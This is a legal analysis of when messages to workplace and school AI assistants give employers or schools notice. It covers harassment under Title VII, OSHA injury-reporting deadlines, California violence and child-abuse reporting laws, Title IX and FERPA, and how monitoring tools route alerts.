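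The Texas Supreme Court reinstated the ruling for Fossil without deciding whether the email existed. It reasoned that even if Harris had sent it, Fossil got rid of Brown about a month later, and it didn't matter that Fossil acted on information from someone else. Harris had resigned within days of the supposed email. She worked at most three more shifts after it and offered no evidence of harassment on any of them. The court also said that complainants often face some delay, citing a 1987 opinion that made the same point and decisions that had accepted delays of nine, 11 and 21 days.

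The remaining question was what Fossil knew in the months before the email. The court held that an employer has actual knowledge when an "appropriate person" learns of the harassment, meaning someone with authority to deal with it or a duty to report it. Fossil's policy gave those roles to managers and human resources. Several of Brown's colleagues, including at least one keyholder, knew what he was doing, but nothing in their job descriptions required them to report it.

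Constructive knowledge depends on the same people. The harassment has to be so open and pervasive that they would have known of it if the company had "opened its corporate eyes", and most of Brown's took place on social media. The court added that constructive knowledge is less likely where an employer has a procedure for reporting harassment. It presumably reasoned that managers who receive no reports have some reason to believe that nothing is wrong. That makes sense only if the procedure works. Harris disputed that it did, and the court did not pursue the point.

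*Fossil* was decided under a Texas statute modelled on Title VII. The court followed federal cases largely because neither side proposed another approach, so judges elsewhere may find the decision persuasive but need not follow it. Texas has also tightened its law, which now requires employers to take "immediate and appropriate corrective action" for conduct since September 2021.

### When the first recipient is an AI

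The courts have not settled whether a message to an HR chatbot gives the employer notice, and no official guidance on the question from 2025 or 2026 has come to light. A court would probably begin with the "appropriate persons" test. Read literally, the test favours the employer, because software is not a person and, on the conventional view, is not an agent either.

The federal decisions behind the test are less literal and consider what job the employer gave to whoever received the complaint. One court reasoned that an organisation which designates people to receive complaints "sends a clear signal" that they can accept notice. The federal appeals court in New York also counts notice to a co-worker with a "strong de facto duty" to carry complaints to management. An employer whose policy tells staff to raise concerns with the HR assistant has chosen the assistant to receive complaints. To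 show that it had no notice, the employer would have to argue that an employee who followed the policy had not complained, which would be hard to argue credibly.

If the employer introduced the assistant only for questions about pay and holidays, the worker has a much harder case, because she must show that someone in HR should have known about the harassment. A log on the employer's server is easier to see than Brown's private messages were, but one conversation is hardly "open and pervasive". Leora Eisenstadt, in *#MeTooBots and the AI Workplace*, notes that when the victim has not reported the harassment, most courts find constructive knowledge only if it amounts to a campaign. Under current case law, a worker whose message sat unread in a general-purpose assistant would probably lose a claim about harassment by a co-worker.

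In *Fossil*, the court measured the company's promptness from the date of the supposed email, not from the day a manager first heard Harris's name. If a chat counts as notice, the employer's time to respond presumably starts when the worker sends the message. An employer that reviews its logs once a quarter could then be months late before anyone reads the complaint.

### Bots that take complaints and bots that look for them

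Some software is designed to take complaints. Spot, a free public chatbot, asks a series of questions, records the typed answers and can turn them into a report. Mondaq's *CHERYL And Employer Liability For Cybernetic Harassment* reports that one of its founders, a memory expert, argued that Spot captures details better than a human interviewer because it has no preconceptions. In *Harassment interviews conducted by AI?*, the law firm Constangy answers the title's question with "No. Heck, no." The firm accepts that an employee may have to make a first complaint to a recorded hotline, but it wants a human, preferably from HR, to conduct the interview that follows.

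That seems a sensible place to draw the line. Taking down a first account requires patience and accuracy, but an interviewer also has to notice what the worker is leaving out, and may have to decide that day whether she can safely go back to her desk. Whether the employer has notice depends on where the report goes. The employer has a clear written complaint if the report reaches HR, but nothing if the worker keeps it to herself. The same is true of reports made to independent tools. *Women Battling Workplace Discrimination Create AI Chatbot* (Messa, 2024) describes one that helps people find out whether they are victims of sexual harassment. A worker may feel that she has told someone, even though she has told nobody at her firm.

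The "#MeTooBots" that Eisenstadt describes scan company email, documents and chat for signs of harassment without waiting for a complaint, and send whatever looks suspicious to an HR manager or a lawyer. Vendors sell them as a remedy for underreporting. Research that Eisenstadt cites found that only a quarter to a third of people harassed at work tell a supervisor or union representative, and that between 2% and 13% file a formal complaint.

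Her technical objections are dated. She relies on a 2017 review in which most of the better language tools were 70–75% accurate, and on a system that classified examples of African-American Vernacular English as Danish with 99.9% confidence. Those results are a poor guide to tools built on 2026 models. Context is still a problem, though, because whether a remark is harassment can depend on what happened between two people in person months earlier, which an email scanner has no record of.

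Her legal objection has held up better. She argues that an employer that claims to monitor everything can no longer plead that it did not know. She imagines a woman who receives sexual emails in a language the tool cannot read. The woman doesn't complain, because she knows about the monitoring and assumes that management has seen the emails and does not care. A court would almost automatically dismiss her case if the employer had no such tool, but because it does, the woman can argue that it should have known.

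This argument may go too far, because negligence is about reasonable care, and an employer whose decent tool missed something can reply that it took more care than most. The argument is much stronger where the tool flagged the problem and HR ignored it.

### Secrecy and retaliation

Workers often confide on condition that nobody does anything, as happened in *Fossil*. In late April the store manager heard that Brown might be harassing another sales associate, K.K. She did not immediately go to human resources or approach K.K., because K.K. had spoken in confidence and the manager wanted her to feel comfortable coming forward. Her reason was humane, but Fossil's policy required managers to report suspected harassment to human resources. The delay did not hurt Fossil in Harris's lawsuit, but if Brown had harassed K.K. again in the meantime, K.K. would have had a stronger case than Harris did.

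The regulation on harassment by co-workers makes no exception for a victim who asks for secrecy, and other employees whom the harasser might target have not asked for it. An employer can promise to tell only those who need to know. The 2024 guidance called for "adequate confidentiality protections" in any complaint process, which falls well short of complete secrecy. If an assistant replies "this stays between us," HR may have to break that promise as soon as someone reads the employee's message.

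Fear of retaliation is the most common reason workers don't report harassment. Title VII forbids employers from punishing a worker because she "opposed" an unlawful practice or took part in a formal proceeding, such as an EEOC charge. In *Crawford v. Metropolitan Government of Nashville* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a worker who describes harassment in response to her employer's questions has opposed it. Justice Alito agreed but warned in a separate opinion against protecting silent opposition.

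Eisenstadt sees a gap in retaliation protection when a monitoring tool finds the harassing emails, because the victim has not opposed anything. If HR then investigates and moves a popular manager, the victim's name leaks, and her team stops inviting her to meetings, she may have no retaliation claim. A sympathetic court could still treat the shunning as part of the harassment. Her position improves once HR interviews her and she describes what happened, because *Crawford* then applies.

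Unlike the victim of intercepted emails, a worker who types a complaint into the HR assistant has put her objection into her employer's system. She still has to show that her employer knew of it when it punished her, so an unread log is a problem here too. A passing remark also may not count as opposition. In a 2011 wage-law case, *Kasten v. Saint-Gobain*, the Supreme Court required a complaint clear enough for a reasonable employer to understand it as an assertion of legal rights. The legal scholar Matthew Green would also protect opposition that reaches the employer indirectly or by accident. His approach would help people who mention harassment to a chatbot while asking about something else, but Eisenstadt reports that lower courts have largely followed Alito.

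### A question about shifts

Suppose a shop worker types this into her employer's HR assistant: "How do I swap out of Thursdays? I'm always closing with Dan and he keeps touching me." The assistant explains how to request a swap and, with her agreement, submits the form. The form has no field for her reason. The rota manager approves the swap, and the next week Dan is on her Friday shift.

Her words are probably explicit enough. In the 2024 guidance, the EEOC did not require "magic words". A complaint only had to identify potentially harassing conduct in some way. The EEOC thought that calling a colleague "rude" might not be enough, but that evidence of "unwanted touching" probably would be. She did not write "unwanted", but her question about how to get away from him suggests it.

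One of the EEOC's examples is close to the shop worker's case. Susan asks to change her schedule when she is due to work alone with Jim. Colleagues tell her supervisor, Barb, that Susan wants to avoid him, and Jim admits to Barb that he may have done something he shouldn't have. When Barb asks Susan about it, Susan turns red and tearful and says she can't talk about it. Barb says that's good, because she doesn't want to know. The EEOC concluded that Barb knew enough to be obliged to act. Harris never told her managers why she wanted different shifts. The shop worker's case falls between these two, because she told the software her reason but the rota manager saw only a form.

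**If Dan is a co-worker**, she has to show that an appropriate person knew or should have known about the harassment. The rota manager counts as one if company policy requires managers to report harassment, but he has read nothing about touching. If the assistant had copied "he keeps touching me" into the request, the employer would have had actual notice as soon as he read it, and would have had to act promptly, probably by keeping her and Dan apart while someone spoke to each of them. Because it didn't, she must argue that the assistant was a channel for complaints or that HR should have been reading the log. If the employer presented the assistant as a tool for rotas and leave, she will probably fail on both until someone in HR reads the chat.

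**If Dan is the store manager**, with power to hire and fire, she does not have to prove that anyone else knew. If the touching is severe or pervasive enough to be unlawful, the employer is liable unless it proves the *Faragher/Ellerth* defence. If Dan demotes her for refusing him, the employer has no defence. The employer will cite its harassment policy and point out that she asked only about shifts. She will reply that she told the HR tool her employer gave her, and that it sent back instructions for a form. That is a good reply, but it would be weaker if the assistant had offered to put her in touch with a named person in HR and she had declined.

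If Dan also approves the rota, an assistant that forwards her request and the reason for it to "the responsible manager" sends Dan her complaint about him. The EEOC's 2024 guidance called for harassment policies that let employees report to someone other than their harasser, and an employer that sends every message up the line of management removes that option.

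## Does telling a workplace assistant about an injury or hazard start OSHA's clock?

An employer may have only hours to act after a serious injury at work. By comparison, an employer that learns of harassment must act promptly, but courts have accepted delays of a week or more. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the US Department of Labor, enforces the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which makes employers responsible for keeping their workplaces safe. Some states run their own OSHA-approved programmes, which can set stricter deadlines.

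### What an employer must report, and how fast

Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Recording and Reporting Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* (29 CFR Part 1904), every employer covered by the Act must report a work-related death to OSHA within eight hours, and an employee's in-patient hospitalization, amputation or loss of an eye within 24 hours. Employers must report a death only if it occurs within 30 days of the accident, and the other events only if they occur within 24 hours of it. "In-patient" means formally admitted for care or treatment, so a night under observation does not count.

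Most employers with more than ten employees must also keep a log of injuries, although many low-hazard industries are exempt. The log covers less serious cases, such as an injury that needs more than first aid or keeps someone off work. The employer must make the entry within seven calendar days of "receiving information" that a recordable injury has occurred.

An employer's time to report to OSHA runs from the death, hospital admission or amputation, not from the accident that caused it. OSHA's *Occupational Injury and Illness Recording and Reporting Requirements* (2014), which introduced the present deadlines, gives the example of an employee who is hurt at 11:00 on a Thursday and admitted to hospital at 15:00. If the employer learns of the admission immediately, its report is due at 15:00 on Friday. If the employer finds out late, section 1904.39(b)(7) starts the period when someone reports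 the event "to you or to any of your agent(s)". If the employer knows about the event but not that work caused it, paragraph (b)(8) starts the period when the employer or any of its agents learns of the connection.

### A message at two in the morning

Suppose a machine injures a warehouse worker at 22:00 on Friday and a hospital admits him for surgery a few hours later. At 02:00 on Saturday a colleague tells the company's assistant about the accident and the admission. Nobody in HR opens the chat until 09:00 on Monday.

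| What starts the clock | When it starts | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| The message to the assistant | Saturday, 02:00 | Sunday, 02:00 |
| A supervisor hearing of the admission at 06:00 | Saturday, 06:00 | Sunday, 06:00 |
| HR reading the chat | Monday, 09:00 | Tuesday, 09:00 |

The first and last deadlines are 55 hours apart. If the message counts as notice, the employer has missed its deadline before HR gets to work on Monday. The supervisor's row matters because someone in charge often hears about a bad accident the same night. But a supervisor who saw the ambulance leave may not know that the hospital admitted the man, which is the event the employer has to report.

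If the assistant is the employer's agent, the clock starts at 02:00 on Saturday. Part 1904 does not define "agent", and on the conventional view software cannot be one. The history of the rule also helps the employer. Before 2015 the clock could start when someone told any of the employer's "agent(s) or employee(s)". Morganite Industries objected that an injured man knows he is in hospital, but the people able to make the report may not know. OSHA agreed and removed "employee(s)", so the colleague's own knowledge no longer counts. The National Association of Manufacturers had asked about almost exactly this case, where a worker is hurt on a weekend or overnight shift and the employer hears nothing until the next business day. OSHA answered that employers need to report only events that someone has reported to them or their agents.

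The better argument for an early deadline is that if an employer has told its staff to report injuries through the assistant, a worker who does so has reported the injury to the employer. Section 1904.35 requires an employer to tell each employee how "to report a work-related injury or illness to you", and "you" here means the employer. This argument doesn't depend on whether software can be an agent.

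The employer might reply that a message isn't a report until a person reads it, and that OSHA itself doesn't let employers report by email or by leaving a message on an answering machine. But OSHA excluded email because it couldn't be sure of getting all the required details. It does accept reports through a web form, which rejects a submission if a required field is blank. An assistant taking an injury report at night looks much like that form. An employer that has made its assistant the official reporting channel should therefore plan for the Sunday deadline, while one that introduced it to answer payroll questions has a reasonable case for Tuesday.

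California's rule is stricter. It requires employers to report a serious injury within eight hours of when they knew, or "with diligent inquiry would have known", about it. Because the deadline can run from constructive knowledge, an unread message could start the clock even if the assistant is neither an agent nor an official channel. If a diligent employer would have seen the message as it arrived, the report would be due at 10:00 on Saturday.

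The start date matters less for the injury log, because counting from Saturday instead of Monday moves the deadline by two days, and employers have to add newly discovered cases to old logs for five years anyway. Under OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*, its instructions to inspectors, an employer that reports late has not violated the reporting rule if the local OSHA director learns of the event from someone else before the deadline.

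OSHA does not appear to have issued any guidance on AI reporting channels. J. J. Keller's *OSHA releases 7 new LOIs on workplace safety and health requirements* (2025) lists that year's letters of interpretation. In the most relevant one, OSHA (2025) answered a company that asked whether software-generated documents could replace the official injury forms. A February 2026 letter on recording injuries dealt with lithium-ion batteries.

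### Is a bot a reasonable way to report an injury?

Employers may design their own reporting procedure, but it must be reasonable. Under section 1904.35, a procedure is unreasonable if it would discourage a reasonable employee from accurately reporting an injury or illness. OSHA's *Improve Tracking of Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* gives examples, such as making an employee travel a long way to report or tell several levels of management about the same injury. A rule that employees must report immediately is also unreasonable if it makes no allowance for injuries that develop slowly. In OSHA's example, an employer may not discipline a man for late reporting if he twists his ankle, feels nothing until the next morning and reports it then.

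A bot could meet these standards well because it is available on the night shift, and a worker can use it without finding a manager or, with a good model, without writing in English. But a bot that takes down the whole story and then tells the worker to repeat it to her supervisor and again to HR comes close to OSHA's own example of a procedure that falls short, as does one that keeps asking whether she is sure the injury happened at work. OSHA also expects employers to consider their employees' literacy and language skills, so a bot that accepts only typed reports may be a poor sole channel for workers who seldom type.

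Misclassification is the harder problem, because the legal categories do not match how people describe injuries. An amputation under Part 1904 includes the loss of a fingertip, with or without bone, and a finger that surgeons later reattached, but not a severed ear or a broken tooth. Even clinicians often use other words. David Bonauto, a physician in Washington State's labour department, sent OSHA an analysis of 1,885 workers' compensation claims that medical records had confirmed as amputations. In more than two-thirds of the cases where someone had lost a protruding body part, the health-care provider's first report did not call it an amputation, and many of these reports described a bruise, a cut or a fracture.

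A bot that alerts a manager only when a worker is admitted to hospital would miss most amputations. Massachusetts hospitals treated 696 work-related amputations in 2007 and 2008, roughly seven in ten of them only in the emergency department.

Suppose a press operator types that the machine caught her finger and that the emergency doctor "had to take the end off". The bot files this as a cut needing medical treatment and queues it for the seven-day log. But she has described an amputation, and if her message counts as a report to her employer, the employer has 24 hours to report it to OSHA. Part 1904 allows extra time if the employer has not yet learned that work caused the injury, but not if it put the injury in the wrong category. If she had written only that the press crushed her finger, and surgeons removed the tip later that day, the 24 hours would start when the employer or its agent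 heard about the surgery, because nobody would have reported an amputation before then.

A cautious employer would have the bot send every injury report to a person on call, who would classify the injury. That means more calls at night, but reporting too much carries little legal risk. Under Part 1904, recording or reporting an injury does not mean that the employer was at fault or broke a rule.

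### Hazards that have not hurt anyone yet

OSHA's eight-hour and 24-hour deadlines depend on an injury, so telling the assistant about a dangerous machine does not start either one. But the employer already has a duty to deal with the machine. Many hazards have their own OSHA standard. For the rest, the Act's "general duty clause" requires employers to keep the workplace clear of "recognized hazards" that are likely to kill or seriously injure their employees. To prove a violation of the clause, OSHA must show that the employer exposed its own employees to such a hazard and that there was a feasible way to correct it.

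OSHA's forklift standard does not deal with seat belts, so the manual tells inspectors that they can cite an employer under the general duty clause for not making drivers wear the belts fitted to their trucks. Suppose three drivers tell the assistant over a month that the belt on truck 3 no longer latches, and nobody reads the messages. OSHA can use other evidence, such as the manufacturer's warnings, to show that the hazard is recognised. The messages matter more to whether the employer knew about the faulty belt on truck 3.

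A violation is "serious" under the Act only if the employer knew of it or could have known "with the exercise of reasonable diligence". The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., applied the same test in *Summit Contractors, Inc. v. Secretary of Labor*, and noted that a supervisor's knowledge counts as the company's. The employer must know about the violation itself, and a general awareness of danger may not be enough. National Law Review describes a case in which an administrative judge held a company called Armstrong liable for a lineman's injury because his supervisor knew of the hazard. The commission that reviews OSHA's citations disagreed, finding that Armstrong had been diligent and that OSHA had not shown the company knew of the violation.

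Unread messages are stronger evidence here than in a harassment case, because a safety inspector can rely on the employer's failure to look. Under the manual, failing to inspect regularly for readily identifiable hazards is evidence that the employer could have known about them. An employer that asks staff to report hazards to its assistant and then leaves the messages unread for a month will struggle to show that it was diligent.

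One passing remark is much weaker evidence. Under the manual, employees' complaints to supervisors count as proof that an employer recognised a hazard, but not if they were "merely infrequent, off-hand comments". If three drivers report the same belt, their reports form a pattern. Even a diligent employer can learn less from a driver who grumbles about "that death trap" while asking about overtime, though a person reading the message might still ask him which truck he meant.

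Stored warnings can also matter in a private lawsuit. Workers' compensation usually prevents employees from suing their own employer for negligence, but an injured visitor or subcontractor may be able to sue. Morgan Lewis' *Using AI to Improve Safety* (2026) warns that lawyers for injured people may use repeated AI alerts to argue that a company knew of a danger and chose to accept it. If the company had turned down the alerts to reduce noise, they may call this wilful blindness. If it deleted some records and kept others, they may accuse it of destroying evidence. The law firm writes mainly about cameras and prediction tools, and it sells advice on these problems, but the argument also applies to a worker's typed warning. A typed warning may even be more persuasive, because a jury might forgive a company for missing one of the hundreds of alerts a camera system can produce in a shift.

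The firm recommends recording who reviewed each warning, what they decided and why. Such a record would protect an employer that looked at the belt on truck 3 and sensibly repaired a worse fault first, but not one that never looked at the belt.

### Threats of violence

OSHA has no general standard on workplace violence, so it relies on the general duty clause. In 2019 the review commission upheld a citation against Integra Health Management after a client with a history of violence stabbed one of its outreach workers to death. The worker had written in her visit notes that she was not comfortable being alone indoors with him. An employee today might well dictate such a note to an AI assistant. If no supervisor sees it, the next visit may go ahead as planned.

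California has a more specific law, section 6401.9 of its Labor Code. Since July 2024, it has required most employers to have a written violence-prevention plan with effective procedures for accepting and responding to reports. Employers must also log every violent incident, including threats that injure nobody and threats made in writing, such as in electronic messages. Health-care facilities come under a separate rule, and some small workplaces closed to the public are exempt. The state's safety standards board must adopt a fuller regulation by the end of 2026.

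Suppose a driver in Fresno tells the assistant, "Ray in dispatch says he'll run me over if I complain again." Federal law doesn't require an entry in the injury log, because she isn't injured. California law requires her employer to record the threat in its violence log and investigate it. The employer can't simply paste in the chat, because the log must omit details that identify the people involved. If nobody reads her message, the employer will find it hard to show that its procedures for accepting reports were effective, particularly if its violence prevention plan tells employees to use the assistant.

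The outcome is less clear if Ray himself types, "I'm going to run her over on Friday." The statute's definition covers a written statement that conveys an intent to cause physical harm, and it does not expressly require the intended victim to receive it. Ray's lawyer could argue that he was venting to software and threatened nobody. But a manager who reads the message before Friday has learned of a specific danger to an employee, and under the general duty clause the employer could not safely wait to learn whether Ray meant it.

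## When must a school act on what a pupil tells an AI?

Child-abuse reporting laws put the duty to report on individual members of staff. In California, a teacher who suspects abuse and does not report it can go to jail. By contrast, if an employer reports an amputation late, the company pays the fine.

In a 2025 survey by the child-safety organisation Thorn, reported by Education Week (2026), 29% of minors had turned to a chatbot for guidance on a sensitive or intimate topic, and 30% had sought help from one after something scary or confusing happened. They most often use ChatGPT, and teachers don't read those conversations. A school's duties mostly begin when a member of staff sees what a pupil has written. Staff can see it through a chatbot the school provides, or through software that monitors what pupils type into other chatbots.

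### California's reporting law

California's Child Abuse and Neglect Reporting Act lists the state's mandated reporters. Under section 11166 of the Penal Code, reproduced in the Bad Samaritan Laws Database's *Child Abuse and Neglect Reporting Act*, a mandated reporter who knows or reasonably suspects that a child has been abused or neglected must telephone the police or the county's welfare or probation department immediately, or as soon as practicable. She must also send a written report within 36 hours of "receiving the information".

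Reasonable suspicion exists if the facts could lead a reasonable person in the same position, with the same training, to suspect abuse. This is a low threshold, requiring neither certainty nor medical evidence. The test is objective, so a teacher can't escape it by saying that a message didn't worry her if it would have alarmed most of her colleagues.

The legislature has narrowed the definition of general neglect. According to the Los Angeles County Office of Education's *AB 2085 Executive Summary Brief*, general neglect now requires a substantial risk of serious physical harm or illness, and a parent's poverty does not count. A pupil who types that there is nothing to eat at home until her mother gets paid on Friday may need a food parcel rather than a report. Someone has to find out which she needs, regardless of how the software labelled the message.

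The knowledge must also come through the job. A teacher who hears a concern about a neighbour's child at a barbecue hears it as a private person, so the law allows her to report it but does not require her to. If she reads an alert about one of her pupils on her phone at the same barbecue, she learns of it as the pupil's teacher and must report it.

Failing to report is a misdemeanour, punishable by up to six months in a county jail, a fine of $1,000, or both. The maximum rises to a year and $5,000 if the failure was wilful and the child died or suffered great bodily injury. A teacher who tells the principal must still call the authorities. A school may not have a supervisor file the report for the teacher, and an administrator who obstructs a report also risks six months in jail.

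Staff who know about the same case can agree that one of them will report for all, but anyone who learns that the colleague did not report must then do so. If a teacher, a counsellor and a deputy head all read an alert from an AI tool, each has a duty under criminal law to report.

### The 2026 extension

Until the end of 2025, the school staff on California's list of mandated reporters were mainly teachers, aides, administrators and the non-teaching employees of public schools. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 653* (2025) sets out that older list, which left out most volunteers, though the state encouraged them to report.

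A second act, SB 848, widened the list from 1 January 2026. The amended section, published by Counsel Stack, covers every employee and board member of a school district, charter school or private school. It also covers adult volunteers who deal with pupils away from the immediate supervision of a parent or school employee, and contractors "whose duties require contact with or supervision of pupils".

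The change extends mandated reporting to some of the people most likely to see a chat log. The old list probably left out a private school's IT technician, and certainly left out a parent who helps at a homework club where children use the AI tutor. Both may now have to report what they read. According to the law firm AALRR's *SB 848 Amends and Expands Mandated Reporter Definition and Training Requirements* (2026), board members and contractors have had to complete training since January, and private-school staff and volunteers since July. Mandated reporters who haven't completed the training must still report.

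### The tutor, the teacher and the vendor's reviewer

Suppose a sixteen-year-old types "my supervisor keeps touching me" into her school's AI tutor, meaning the manager at her Saturday job. The tutor is not a mandated reporter, because the legal list of reporters covers people who do certain work or hold certain licences. If nobody at the school reads the message, probably nobody has broken the reporting law, but the school could still face a negligence claim if it ignored its own alerts.

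A teacher who reads the flag, by contrast, has learned of possible sexual abuse through her job. It doesn't matter that the manager has no connection to the school, because California's definition isn't limited to parents and carers. "Touching" might mean a hand on the shoulder, so the teacher may reasonably ask the girl what she meant. If the girl won't talk, the original message is probably still enough to require a report.

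(If the girl had typed the same words into the shop's HR assistant, the HR officer who read them would have had two jobs to do. California also makes HR staff who handle complaints mandated reporters if the business employs minors, so the officer would have to call the authorities as well as deal with the manager.)

Suppose the alert reaches the teacher's inbox at 19:00 on Friday and she opens it at 08:00 on Monday, 61 hours later. If she "received" the information on Friday, the 36 hours for her written report have already passed. The better reading is that they start on Monday, because the duty depends on what she knows or suspects, and the section has nothing like OSHA's rule about telling an employer's agents. Her argument would be weaker if she had seen the subject line on Friday, guessed what the message was about and not opened it.

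It is hard to say whether SB 848 covers the staff of the company that supplies the tutor. Its wording on contractors plainly fits a sports coach from an outside firm. Read literally, a prosecutor could argue, it also fits the AI company, because the company's product exchanges messages with pupils. But the contractors it covers have to prove that they have completed training in spotting abuse, which suggests that the legislature had people in mind.

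Whether it covers the company's employees depends on what they do. A reviewer who reads flagged chats and decides which ones to send to the school never communicates with the child, and few people would call that contact. An older entry covers employees of private organisations whose duties require "direct contact and supervision of children", which fits her even less well. A colleague who messages or telephones pupils in a crisis has contact with them and is probably a mandated reporter. A reviewer with a California licence as a psychologist or clinical social worker is on the list whatever her job title.

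Computer technicians have their own entry, but it requires them to report only sexual images of children under 16. A technician who, while fixing a fault, finds a pupil's written account of a beating would not have to report it under that entry, but may choose to, as anyone may.

During the school day this gap may not matter much, because the reviewer can pass a pupil's message to a teacher who has to report it. The gap matters more at night and in the holidays, when the reviewer may be the only person who has seen the message.

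### Other states

Every state has a law naming people who must report suspected abuse (Child Welfare Information Gateway, *Mandatory Reporters of Child Abuse and Neglect*, 2015), but the lists differ. Some states, including Texas and New Jersey, require anyone who suspects abuse to report it. That includes the vendor's reviewer, though if she works in another state, a court may have to decide which state's law applies to her.

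States also differ on whose abuse must be reported. In some, the reporting law covers only parents and others responsible for the child, so it may not cover the Saturday manager, although what he did can still be a crime. Some states have separate procedures for school and hospital staff, such as requiring them to notify the head of the institution as well. Similar laws protect elderly and dependent adults, but these matter more to clinics than to schools.

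### Sexual harassment and Title IX

If the person touching the girl is a coach or a classmate, the school itself also has a duty under Title IX of the Education Amendments of 1972, which forbids sex discrimination, including sexual harassment, in schools that receive federal money. The Department of Education's 2020 rule on Title IX came back into force in January 2025, when a federal court in Kentucky struck down the 2024 rule that had replaced it.

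Under the 2020 rule, a school must respond promptly once it has "actual knowledge" of sexual harassment in its own programmes. Its response must not be "deliberately indifferent", meaning clearly unreasonable in light of what it knew. A university has actual knowledge when its Title IX coordinator, or an official with the power to take corrective action, receives notice. For elementary and secondary schools, notice to any employee is enough, so the school has actual knowledge if an IT technician reads "Coach keeps touching me" while restoring a backup. In *Fossil*, by contrast, a keyholder's knowledge did not count against the company.

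The 2020 rule is much more lenient toward schools than Title VII is toward employers when nobody reads a message, because it does not accept constructive notice. A school that hasn't opened a flag does not have actual knowledge. A vendor's reviewer is not the school's employee, so her reading the message probably doesn't give the school knowledge either, until she passes it on. This gives schools an incentive to leave alerts unopened, although a court could treat that habit as wilful blindness.

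Once the school knows, its Title IX coordinator must contact the pupil, offer support such as a change of class, and explain how to make a formal complaint. The rule requires a full investigation only if the pupil, a parent or the coordinator makes a formal complaint. The rule covers sexual assault and demands by staff for sexual favours in return for a benefit. Other unwelcome sexual conduct must be so severe, pervasive and objectively offensive that it effectively denies the pupil equal access to education, so a single crude remark will rarely qualify. A pupil who sues for damages faces a stricter test of the school's knowledge. Under *Gebser v. Lago Vista* (1998), she must show that an official with authority to correct the problem actually knew of it.

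Owasso, Oklahoma, shows how software alerts could affect what a school district is held to know. In 2024 Nex Benedict, a nonbinary teenager at the high school there, died by suicide after relentless bullying. The Department of Education later found that the district had responded with deliberate indifference to some families' reports of sexual harassment, according to Bryan and Lurye (2025), in *Why does my boyfriend hit me?*, an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press (AP). The district had also received close to 1,000 alerts from its monitoring software in the 2023–24 school year, 168 of them for harassment. The finding concerned the families' reports, and some of the 168 alerts may have had nothing to do with sex. But whenever an employee opened an alert that described sexual harassment at school, the district arguably had actual knowledge of it.

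### Whom the school may tell

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) generally forbids schools from releasing personal information from a pupil's education records without a parent's consent. A chat transcript probably counts as an education record if it is about an identifiable pupil and the school or a vendor acting for the school keeps it.

FERPA has an exception for health or safety emergencies. If a school finds an "articulable and significant threat" to the pupil or to others, it may disclose what is needed to anyone who needs the information to protect them, such as the police, a doctor or the parents of a threatened classmate. The school must record the threat and whom it told. The Department of Education will not substitute its own judgment for the school's if the school had a rational basis for its decision at the time. The exception permits disclosure but does not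 require it.

The emergency exception also calls for a judgement about a particular threat, so a standing feed of alerts to an outside police force is hard to fit within it. *Hidden Harms* (2022), a survey report by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), found that 37% of teachers at schools that monitored pupils outside school hours said the police received after-hours alerts directly. CDT campaigns on digital rights and is critical of monitoring, and teachers may not know exactly where alerts go. A school has more freedom to share records with its own resource officer, whom it can designate as a school official.

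FERPA can also put a child at risk, because it generally gives parents the right to inspect the education records of a child under 18. If a boy tells the AI tutor that his father hits him, and the school keeps the transcript, his father may have the right to see it.

### How school products pass on a disclosure

Kira Learning, which makes an AI tutor for schools, says in *AI Companion* that teachers can read pupils' chat logs. If a pupil mentions being hurt by someone, planning to hurt someone else or intending self-harm, the teacher of record receives a notification with the pupil's name and what the pupil wrote. The company reminds teachers in the United States that they may be mandated reporters, and advises them to call 911 if a pupil is in immediate danger.

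This has an advantage, because the message goes straight to someone with a legal duty and contains enough detail to act on. But Kira mentions only one recipient. If a girl writes that her maths teacher touches her, and he is the teacher of record, the notification goes to him. Under the 2020 Title IX rule, the school would still not have actual knowledge, because the only official who knew would be the alleged harasser. The shop worker had the same problem when her assistant forwarded her complaint to the manager it was about.

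Kira also writes that teachers in many states must report suicidal thoughts as well as abuse. California's reporting act covers only abuse and neglect, so a pupil's suicidal thoughts alone don't require a report under it. The teacher still needs to act under the school's suicide-prevention procedures and its ordinary duty of care, and should consider whether abuse is contributing to the pupil's suicidal thoughts.

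An AI therapy platform in Putnam County, Florida, sends its alerts to a counsellor, who is better placed than a maths teacher to assess a suicide risk. The Guardian's *Schools are using AI counselors to track students’ mental health* describes Brittani Phillips, a middle-school counsellor there, checking her phone at about seven in the evening after the platform flagged a pupil. Pupils use the platform outside school hours, so somebody has to be on duty in the evening, or alerts go unread until morning.

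Gaggle, a company whose software monitors about 6 million pupils in roughly 1,500 districts, uses an algorithm to scan what pupils write and send screenshots of flagged material to its own employees. These reviewers alert the school if the danger may be serious. If it looks imminent, Gaggle telephones school officials. In the rare case that nobody answers, it may ask the police for a welfare check. Their work should spare teachers some false alarms, but the reviewers' status under California's reporting law is unclear.

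Many companies have no such reviewers. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 school-monitoring companies. Ten reported using AI to flag pupils' activity, but only six had people who reviewed the flags. Twelve monitored pupils around the clock. Two offered crisis response by their own staff, who could contact the police at their discretion. Those two companies come closest to making the school's decision for it, and their staff are the most likely to be mandated reporters if they speak to pupils.

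### How many alerts are real

There is far more evidence on monitoring software than on AI tutors, and it is useful here partly because the software also picks up what pupils type into other companies' chatbots. In DeLand, Florida, police arrested a 13-year-old after a school monitoring system flagged that he had allegedly asked ChatGPT how to kill his friend in the middle of class (Gizmodo, *Teen Arrested After Asking ChatGPT How to Kill His Friend, Police Say*). The school could learn of the question without OpenAI telling anyone. In the CDT survey reported in *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), 89% of teachers and 87% of high-school students said their school monitors pupils' online activity, but only half of parents did.

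The best figures on accuracy come from Lawrence, Kansas, where the AP obtained the district's data through a records request. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reported that Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and that school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. Over 200 came from homework. Gaggle flagged one student, Natasha Torkzaban, for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". Pupils in a photography class had to see the principal about suspected nudity in pictures that contained none. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

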